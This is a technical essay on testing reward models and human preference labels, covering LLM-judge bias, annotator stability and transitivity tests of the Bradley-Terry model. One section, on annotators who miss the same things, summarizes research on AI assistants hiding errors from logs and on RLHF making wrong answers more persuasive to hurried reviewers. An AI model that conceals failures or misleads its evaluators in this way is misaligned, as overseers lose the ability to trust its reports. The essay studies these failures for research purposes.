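Asking the judge whether it recognizes a student's work won't reveal family bias. The judges did no better than chance at this, although a small classifier could tell which of three students had written a response 82% of the time. Human labels work better. The tester takes human-labeled pairs in which one response comes from a relative of the judge, and counts how often the judge wrongly favors each response. If the judge has no family bias, the two error rates should be about equal. For GPT-4 and models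 trained on its outputs, Li and colleagues found a gap of 17.8 points. Changing the prompt did not reduce the gap, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set cut it to 7.3 points.

An unrelated judge is a better choice, but it can still make the same mistakes as the reward model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When both were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated those more accurate than itself.

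A panel of judges suffers from the same overlap. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

In the main experiment, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of independent votes to 1.9, and so did asking the judges to reason before answering. Ten human labels per question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

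*SynthAVE* (2026), on labeling products for online shops, found slightly more benefit from mixed panels. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. Neither experiment justifies counting each judge's vote as independent evidence.

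LLM judges still differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of its four judges but not in the fourth. A judge's overall agreement with people would not reveal such differences, so a tester should measure each judge's suspected biases directly, for example with the controlled edits described earlier.

### Gold reward models that obey the formula

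Many experiments replace people with a gold reward model, a second and usually larger reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. This gives researchers unlimited labels and lets them measure errors exactly, which helps them study how a policy exploits errors in the reward model it trains on. But using the gold model's scores as evidence about people is circular, because the gold model relies on its own assumptions about human preferences.

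Sun and colleagues, for example, simulate annotators by setting the chance of a correct label at

$$P(\text{correct label}) = \sigma(\beta\,|\Delta r|)$$

where Δr is the difference between the two gold scores and β controls how careful the annotators are. At β = 0 they flip coins, and as β grows they stop making mistakes. The default is β = 1, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated expert in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) draws its labels from the same formula. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also uses it, after rescaling the rewards so that the average preference probability is 0.9.

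With enough of these labels, a flexible reward model will pass every test of Bradley-Terry, regardless of how people choose. Pairs whose scores differ by 1 will split 73 to 27, the odds of A beating C will equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, and cycles will appear only by chance. Removing the noise from the labels doesn't help, because a gold model that gives each response one score can't produce a cycle. A gold model trained on human preference data may also share the tested reward model's bias toward longer responses.

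Simulation is more informative when the tester deliberately breaks the assumption. For example, half the simulated annotators could follow one gold model and half another, or the labels could contain a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. A planned test that misses the violation needs more data or a better design. If the test finds it, a violation of that size would be detectable, and the tester then has to look for it in real choices.

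### People who miss the same things

New human annotators remove some of these problems, but they may see no more than the original ones did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers by running commands on a user's computer. The annotator sees only the log, and when the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message there or redirect it to a place where nobody will look.

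In their model, the annotator considers everything that could have produced the log and averages the value of those possibilities. The reward model then learns this apparent worth in place of the true worth:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here s is what happened, o(s) is what the annotator saw, B is the probability the annotator assigns to each possibility s′, and G is true worth. Suppose a working installation is worth 2 and a failed one 0, and that an annotator who sees a clean log thinks success and hidden failure equally likely. A hidden failure then looks worth 1 and a visible failure 0. With that margin, 73% of annotators choose the hidden failure, although both installations failed. New annotators with the same logs and beliefs will split the same way, so the reward model will pass a calibration test perfectly.

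Lang and colleagues prove that if what annotators see depends only on what happened, a policy that maximizes apparent worth at the expense of true worth must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, people overrate the policy's work by more than they would overrate the best policy's. In overjustification, the policy gets worse results to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. If researchers know the annotators' beliefs, they can sometimes recover the true worth of each outcome, up to a constant. In other cases several answers remain possible, and some would lead to very bad policies. The direct test is to show the full log to a random half of the annotators and see whether their choices differ from the other half's.

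Annotators can also miss visible errors when they have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised the share of the model's outputs that people accepted as correct by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3 points in a programming experiment, but it barely made the outputs more correct. Among wrong outputs, the share that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, from 47% to 70% and from 30% to 48%, respectively.

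The programming experiment shows how this can fool a validator. In a pilot, people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. A validator with only human verdicts would have judged the reward nearly as good as a person. True correctness correlated less with those verdicts, at 0.49.

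However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They corrected one of the experiments and could not reproduce the effect, though they don't dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They are better evidence that the way a model writes wrong answers can greatly change how often hurried people approve them, because the bugs mainly affected how the models learned to write that way.

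To check whether optimization has made people more likely to accept wrong responses, a tester can compare how often they accept wrong responses from before and after it. Identifying the wrong responses requires some questions with known answers, or experts with more time to check each response.

### Why choices can't reveal their own errors

More choices of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose each response has a worth r, which is how much the person would value it without mistakes, and an error term b, which is how much mistakes add to its appeal. In Bradley-Terry terms, the log-odds of choosing A over B are then

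$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \big[r(A)+b(A)\big] - \big[r(B)+b(B)\big]$$

Only the sum r + b affects the choices, so with a suitable b, any r fits the data perfectly. If 73% of people pick a confident answer over a cautious one, they might like confidence, or they might want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. They might even want the less accurate answer and correctly identify it.

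Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how those wants become behavior, including every bias). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Even an observer who could predict everything the person will ever do could therefore not tell which pair is correct.

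Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Another is that the person wants to perform the actions they perform, and so never makes a mistake. A third takes a sensible account and reverses both the wants and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and acts against those wants. This reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A sensible account has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

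This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. It depends on which programming language is used to measure simplicity, and the claim that sensible accounts are complex is a conjecture. But someone who rejects this part still needs a reason to prefer one explanation of the choices to another, and the choices themselves don't provide one.

Predicting choices requires only r + b, so the theorem matters only if developers also claim that a high score means a response serves people well. They then need an assumption that doesn't come from the choices, and there are several candidates.

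Armstrong and Mindermann propose normative assumptions, which state in advance what counts as a mistake. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A tester might stipulate that a choice is mistaken if it changes when the two responses swap places, or if the annotator retracts it on learning that the chosen answer is false. Because these rules are explicit, other people can examine and dispute them.

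Another reply is to use other kinds of evidence, such as people's stated reasons or their performance on questions with known answers. If annotators accept 40% of confidently stated arithmetic errors, the tester can estimate how much confidence misleads them and adjust for it when interpreting their choices on other subjects, such as medicine. This assumes that they err in a similar way on those subjects. Using stated reasons also requires an assumption, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

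Assuming that errors are bounded may also be enough. Suppose mistakes shift the margin between two responses by at most 0.5. A 73% preference, with a margin of 1, then corresponds to an error-free preference between 62% and 82%, so mistakes can't have reversed it. With a 60% preference, a margin of 0.4, the error-free preference could favor either response. Comparing hurried judgments with careful ones is a reasonable way to estimate the bound.

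### Ranking evidence by independence

Evidence becomes more independent as it relies less on the people, instructions and impressions that produced the training data.

| Evidence, least independent first | What it may still share with the reward model | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source labels | Annotators, instructions, screen layout | Failure to learn those annotators' choices |
| New annotators | Time limits, a partial view, common human biases | Quirks of the original annotators or instructions |
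| Experts with more time or information | Professional habits, facts that nobody could see | Mistakes that hurried annotators missed |
| Checkable outcomes | The choice of what to check | Errors that persuade even experts |
| Later consequences | Little, if they come from real users | Advice that pleased people and served them badly |

An LLM judge's place in this ranking depends on how much its errors overlap with the reward model's. Until the tester has measured that overlap, the judge belongs near the top of the table, with same-source labels.

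The evidence most independent of the reward model is sometimes less relevant to people's preferences. A unit test can show that a program works, but not whether people find the code readable. Experts may also want something different from ordinary users, so when they disagree with new annotators, the annotators should be counted as wrong only on questions where more time or information should change the answer. A practical design has new annotators label all the pairs and experts recheck a random sample to estimate how often the annotators' cheaper labels are wrong.

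A response's later consequences matter most when it leads someone to act. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's recommendation and find out a week later that the product lacks a feature they needed. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating how the decision turns out and collecting feedback only after the evaluator, a person or a language model, has seen the simulated outcome. The evaluator's verdict then doesn't depend on their own guess about the future, but the simulator can share the reward model's errors, so it also needs to be checked against what happens to real users.

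## Testing whether annotators' labels record stable preferences

Even a label that is independent of the reward model is a poor standard for testing the model if the annotator would choose differently three days later.

Social scientists describe two reasons why this happens. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people asked the same policy question months apart gave answers that looked random. A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It is a real judgment, but it can change with the wording, as when people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference datasets contain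 many answers of both kinds.

### Four ways to ask again

To find such answers, a tester asks the same thing again in a way that should leave the answer unchanged.

| Test | Detects | Misses | How many judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item after a delay | Answers that people don't reproduce | Fixed habits, such as always choosing the longer response | 15 to 20 repeats to screen one annotator; about 500 to estimate a dataset's rate within four points |
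| Reword it, keeping the meaning | Answers that depend on wording | Influences common to both versions | About 350 of each version to detect a fall from 70% to 60% |
| Swap the order of the responses | A lean towards one side of the screen | Opposite leans that cancel across people | About 1,000 ordinary comparisons with random sides, to measure a lean within three points |
| Ask several questions about one value | The lack of a coherent position | Coherent positions on the wrong question | Five or more questions, and about 100 people to estimate a correlation within 0.2 |

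Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For important datasets, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% after a week or two. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random. An annotator who flips a coin has only a 2% chance of matching 15 or more of their 20 earlier answers, while one who reproduces 80% of their answers in the long run has an 80% chance. Twenty repeats are too few to reliably distinguish an annotator who reproduces 70% of their answers from one who reproduces 80%.

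Many annotators don't label enough items for even this. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators labeled an average of 225 examples each for MultiPref and 75 each for HelpSteer2, two public preference datasets. Repeating 5% of these would give about 11 and 4 repeats per annotator. With so few repeats, a retest can measure the stability of the whole dataset but gives little information about any one annotator.

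Rewording is harder to do well because it can change the judgment being requested. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" call for the same judgment, but "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a criterion to "Is this response accurate?" If different people see the two versions, the test needs no extra labels, but it shows only how answers shift on average. If the same people see both, the tester must also repeat some questions exactly, because people who change their answers to identical questions will change them for reworded ones too.

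Swapping the order of the responses in a retest also helps detect position bias. An annotator who always clicks the left response will repeat every choice if the layout stays the same, but none if the responses switch sides. A sensible design swaps the sides on half the repeats and compares how often annotators repeat their choices in each half.

Researchers can test whether a person's answers are consistent by asking several questions about the same value. Someone who cares about privacy should usually object both to a response that reveals a stranger's address and to one that helps an employer read private messages. Weak correlations between such answers may mean that people have no settled view, or that they see a relevant difference between the cases.

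An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four tests. To find misreadings like this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how different groups respond to each item and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reach their judgments.

### What a repeat rate can mean

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", although with so few people that gap could be due to chance. The researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so preferences between typical pairs may be less stable.

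People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again later with the order reversed. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

A repeat rate of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of the labels are worthless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suppose that an annotator considers a share η of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. Even on the careful items, the second answer is effectively a guess with probability δ. The chance of getting the same answer twice is then

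$$P(\text{same answer}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta(1-\delta)$$

With 68% agreement, η(1 − δ) is 0.36. The annotator might consider 36% of the items carefully and have a settled view on all of those, or consider every item carefully and have a settled view on only 36%. The repeat rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the annotator needs closer supervision or better questions.

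Mismatched answers can also have a harmless explanation. An annotator who picks their favored response 80% of the time on every pair will give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this 80% rate when the margin between the two responses is 1.4. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak but stable preference like this is a legitimate training signal.

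Asking a third time doesn't help to distinguish a steady lean from a mixture of firm views and guesses, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in either case. With four answers, all would match 41% of the time under a steady lean and 44% under the mixture. A tester would need more than 2,000 items, each asked four times, to detect that difference.

The timing of the changes is more informative, because slips should be about as common within a session as between sessions, while real changes of mind should mostly appear between them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six moral scenarios twice within each session and across up to five sessions. Such studies lose many participants, however. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and people who keep coming back may be more consistent than the rest.

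### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had rated similar items more than once. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people each rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. These ratings are of prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences between responses.

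Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how similar the embeddings were. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM but accepted 0.7 in PluriHarms because it has no repeated prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the score shifts within a person. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

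They then classified 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They judged another 14 to be constructed preferences. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

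These shares don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the sample includes only cases with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so their finding that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from how they defined the category.

The overall rates need similar caution. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so in about half the pairs people gave different scores to responses that were not identical. In a wider count in the paper's appendix, at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. PRISM participants rated up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, so matching on prompts alone would mostly pair different answers to the same question.

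Two ratings of identical text by the same person aren't necessarily a retest. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants saw two responses from the same model side by side, and two replies to a greeting or a thank-you could easily have the same wording. The same exchange can also come after different earlier messages. Four of the paper's nine PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, so it would be worth checking whether some people left the slider untouched.

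In PluriHarms, similar prompts often differ in harm by design. A language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same one. Only seven pairs of prompts met the similarity threshold, and one researcher judged three of these pairs equivalent and four different in harm. On those four, people rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher 106 times, as the researcher expected, but these ratings count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. The clearer failures are the 82 times people rated equivalent prompts more than 15 points apart and the 31 times they rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Together, these are 17% of the observations. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't show how much of that 17% comes from the wording.

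### Random and directional error

The effect of unstable labels on a reward model depends on whether the errors consistently favor one kind of response. If 73% of careful people prefer response A, a margin of 1, and annotators guess at random on 20% of items, the observed rate falls to 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 50% = 68%, and the fitted margin falls to 0.77. Random error lowers the label ceiling and makes the reward model less confident, but the model still ranks A higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain.

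Now suppose B contains an impressive phrase that adds 1.5 to its appeal without improving the answer. Only 38% of people choose A, so the reward model learns to score B higher, and more labels reinforce this error.

In one pair of equivalent questions in PluriHarms, about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. In another pair, requests to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging over about 90 people removed nearly all of the difference in the first pair but left a 15-point gap in the second. If the reactor requests really are equivalent, that gap is a directional error.

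Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators lean towards leniency. They measured each person's inconsistency on each theme, such as child safety or privacy, by dividing the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios. They then simulated panels of five annotators, with 50 as the cutoff for "harmful", and report that filtering out the high-ratio annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

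The appendix gives a smaller figure. When only low-ratio annotators remained, 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) flipped. Another 11 flipped when only high-ratio annotators remained. Together the two groups make up 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure probably combines them.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of instability, because it compares ratings of different prompts. Someone who separates mild questions about child safety from severe ones will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all near 100. Filtering by this ratio may remove people who draw finer distinctions or are more lenient. The flips do show that the choice of annotators can change a safety label, but the same annotators would have to rate the same prompts again to establish whether the flipped labels were less stable.

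### Does the instability matter?

Better statistics solve only part of this problem. A Bradley-Terry model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator and give less weight to people who guess. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the failure: a developer should discard a non-attitude, but fix the instructions if they caused the confusion. Their argument is strong when errors are directional. A model could also include the effect of wording or screen position, but only if the data contain each item in more than one form, so developers would still need to run the tests.

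Random errors average out over a large dataset, but directional errors do not. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much of the error in ordinary preference data is directional. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent labels produces better reward models.

Inattention is a simpler explanation, and the researchers reject it too quickly on the grounds that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks. PluriHarms excluded eight of 108 participants for failing any of three checks, and the rest gave obviously harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and obviously benign ones an average of 7. But someone who isn't paying attention on a tenth of the items still has a 73% chance of passing all three checks. The checks are therefore much worse at catching occasional lapses than at catching people who are careless throughout. Those lapses are also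 hard to predict, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency.

Cost is a weak objection to repeating labels. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Their estimate for rewording is less believable. They allow two to four hours to write 1,000 equivalent pairs, which is at most 14 seconds per pair, even though their own seven pairs show how hard it is to establish equivalence.

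### Checking annotators against experts and each other

Companies commonly check an annotator's quality by having an expert label some of the same items. Liu and colleagues calculate that this takes 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of the four preference datasets they examined. Many pairs in those datasets are close calls, so a careful annotator will often disagree with the expert and a careless one will often agree by luck. Having annotators label the same items twice avoids that problem because it compares each person only with themselves. This advantage depends on careful people rarely changing their answers, and the 68% retest rate suggests that this may not hold for every task.

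Neither method suits ordinary users of a chatbot, who choose their own questions and have no reason to answer twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users one response each from a stronger and a weaker model, then estimating how attentive each user is from how often they pick the stronger model's response. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if 60% of people prefer the stronger model's responses, or attentive only 20% of the time and choosing at random otherwise, if everyone prefers them. The company therefore has to measure the stronger model's win rate separately, and a user with unusual tastes may still look careless.

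Using several reviewers per item reduces random error. If the ratings of any two reviewers correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If nine reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, their average rating has a reliability of 0.79. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967, which implies the reliability of 0.996 that the paper reports. Averaging also changes what agreement with the reviewers means. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that an LLM judge can agree with the average of two experts more than the experts agree with each other, without being better than either expert.

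Reviewers can also agree because they err in the same direction, as LLM judges often do. In *TaP* (2025), LLM annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 response pairs, well above the rate for people. Agreement can also rise because researchers leave out ties and inconsistent labels. *Style Over Substance* (2023) notes that one widely cited figure for agreement between people and LLM judges falls from about 80% to about 60% when these are included.

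Agreement between annotators is most informative when the same annotators also label some pairs twice. If they match each other on 65% of pairs and their own earlier answers on 68%, most of their apparent disagreement comes from individuals giving inconsistent answers, and clearer questions or more labels may help. If they still match each other on 65% but match their own earlier answers on 95%, they have stable preferences that differ, and a reward model that pools their labels will misrepresent many of them, however carefully they label.

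## Testing whether one score per response fits people's choices

Annotators whose preferences never change could still make choices that one score per response can't reproduce. The Bradley-Terry model implies three increasingly strong conditions on how choice rates relate to each other, and people's choices may satisfy one but not the next.

### Transitivity, strong transitivity and additivity

Suppose that at least half of people choose A over B, and at least half choose B over C. Weak stochastic transitivity is the claim that the majority then also favors A over C:

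$$P(A \succ C) \ge \tfrac12$$

Strong stochastic transitivity adds that this preference is at least as lopsided as both of the others:

$$P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$$

Additivity is the full Bradley-Terry claim. If L is the log-odds of a choice, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), then

$$L(A,C) = L(A,B) + L(B,C)$$

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) explains that some set of scores can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if weak stochastic transitivity holds. But training may not find those scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Scores that match the majority would rank A first. But if the data contain each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B has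 130 wins and A has 120, so the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A.

Strong stochastic transitivity rules out this reversal, because a response that beats another head-to-head must do at least as well as the loser against every other response. Additivity is a stronger condition, under which one score per response gives the correct margins as well as the correct order.

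One reason to doubt strong stochastic transitivity is that people agree much more when two responses differ in one visible detail than when they differ in many ways. Suppose people are evenly split between two cover letters, one of which has a typo. If the typo is corrected, 99% may prefer the corrected letter to the original. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires at least 99% to prefer the corrected letter to the other one too, but correcting one typo probably shifts the even split only slightly.

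### A worked example

Take the earlier case in which 73% of people choose A over B, 73% choose B over C, and Bradley-Terry predicts that 88% choose A over C. Suppose that in 200 trials only 60% do. If the other two rates also come from 200 trials each, the three claims fare as follows:

| Claim | Required rate for A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Holds: the 95% interval is 53% to 67% |
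| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 73% | Fails: the shortfall is 13 points, give or take 9 |
| Additivity | 88% | Fails: the gap is far larger than sampling error |

The 88% is itself an estimate. Sampling error in the two rates behind it means that the prediction could be anything from 82% to 92%. A proper test includes the error in all three rates, using the fact that the variance of an estimated log-odds is about 1/(nP(1 − P)) for n trials:

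$$z = \frac{L(A,B)+L(B,C)-L(A,C)}{\sqrt{\sum \frac{1}{nP(1-P)}}} = \frac{0.995+0.995-0.405}{0.268} = 5.9$$

If additivity held, a value beyond 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so 5.9 is decisive evidence against it. If 75% had chosen A over C, strong stochastic transitivity would have held, but additivity would still have failed (z = 3.2).

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices predicts 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C. Each prediction is off by about 12 points, but the model still favors the majority's choice in every pair, so no model could have higher accuracy.

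### Separating real cycles from chance

With few judgments per pair, a tester can count cycles, but some will appear by chance even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. If the true preference rates are 73%, 73% and 88%, 13% of triples form a cycle with one judgment per pair, and about 3% do when each pair is decided by the majority of five judgments. The tester therefore has to compare the observed cycle rate with the rate Bradley-Terry predicts for the same number of judgments per pair.

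*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models' choices between films, compares the number of cycles in those choices with two baselines. Both keep the same pairs and the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data. The first replaces every choice with a coin flip, so finding fewer cycles in the real data shows only that the choices aren't random. The second draws choices from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, so finding more cycles in the real data counts against a single score. The study also leaves out a fifth of the pairs at a time and checks whether scores fitted to the rest predict them, which tests additivity across the whole dataset.

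Testers can also compare the directions of the cycles. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds around a triple multiply to 1, so "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as its reverse, whatever the margins. A tester can check this by building many triples with the same pattern, such as a curt but accurate answer, a friendly but incomplete one and a long, cautious one, and collecting one independent judgment on each pair. With the rates in the worked example, 21% of triples would cycle in one direction and 4% in the other.

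Rejecting weak stochastic transitivity for a particular triple takes more evidence, because all three majorities around the cycle must be convincing. With 200 judgments per pair, each majority needs at least 113 votes, so three majorities of 53% are not evidence of a cycle.

For strong stochastic transitivity, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure the average shortfall over all triples:

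$$D = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\ \max\{P(A \succ B), P(B \succ C)\} - P(A \succ C)\big)$$

They order the items in each triple by their average win rates. Because noise alone makes D positive, they also fit a curve on which the predicted choice rate never falls as the gap between two items' average win rates grows. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from that curve, with the real number of comparisons per pair, and count how often D is at least as large as in the real data. The curve can have any rising shape, so the test doesn't depend on the logistic function. But the test relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so a D only slightly larger than the simulated values is weak evidence, even if the difference is statistically significant.

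### People choosing among gambles

Most of the evidence about people comes from choices between gambles. In 1969 the psychologist Tversky used sets of gambles such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will take the larger prize in each neighboring pair. But the odds of the first and last gambles differ too much to ignore, so the same person may choose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one, which completes a cycle. Tversky concluded that some people did this systematically.

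Tversky's conclusion remained controversial. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) wrote in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. *Transitivity of preferences*, a later review, reconsidered his data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

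One of the review's objections is that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. Imagine someone who ranks three gambles ABC a third of the time, BCA a third of the time and CAB the rest. That person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. But changing rankings can explain only so much, because any mixture of them must satisfy

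$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

The two-thirds cycle gives exactly 1. A cycle in which each option beats the next 70% of the time gives 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce it, whether the rankings come from one person whose preferences vary or from many people with different tastes. The worked example gives 0.86, so a mixture could explain why it fails additivity.

Testers should use conditions like these rather than invent their own index. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticized *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for classifying people by an ad hoc index that was not based on a model of choice, and reclassified the participants.

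Strong stochastic transitivity has fared worse. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, who found little evidence against the weak version but plenty against the strong one. The theory's simulations illustrate a pattern that experiments have found. The simulated person always prefers an 80% chance of 40 to a sure 25, but never to a sure 33. They prefer a 25% chance of 180 to those same sure amounts 76% and 30% of the time. The 80% gamble is therefore chosen more often than the 25% gamble against 25 but less often against 33, which strong stochastic transitivity forbids. As with the cover letters, some options are easier to compare than others.

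Majority cycles can also be common when an experimenter chooses options likely to produce them. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of three lotteries in which A will probably pay more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. For some of these sets, a cycle was the most common pattern of choices, even after the researchers considered whether noise could explain it.

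AI responses could have the same structure. Suppose three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for tone; and C, A, B for brevity. A reader who prefers whichever response is better on more qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A tester who wants to find such cycles should include triples like this, since random triples may contain very few.

### Comparisons of AI responses

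Few studies have directly tested these claims on people's comparisons of AI responses. Chawla and colleagues reject strong stochastic transitivity, but for the choices of seven language models. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The violations persisted when the researchers held the prompt's wording and the order of the options fixed. On jokes, the task most like comparing responses, violations typically exceeded the chance rate by only 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. This test did not include human choices, although a later analysis that looked for several rankings in the data did.

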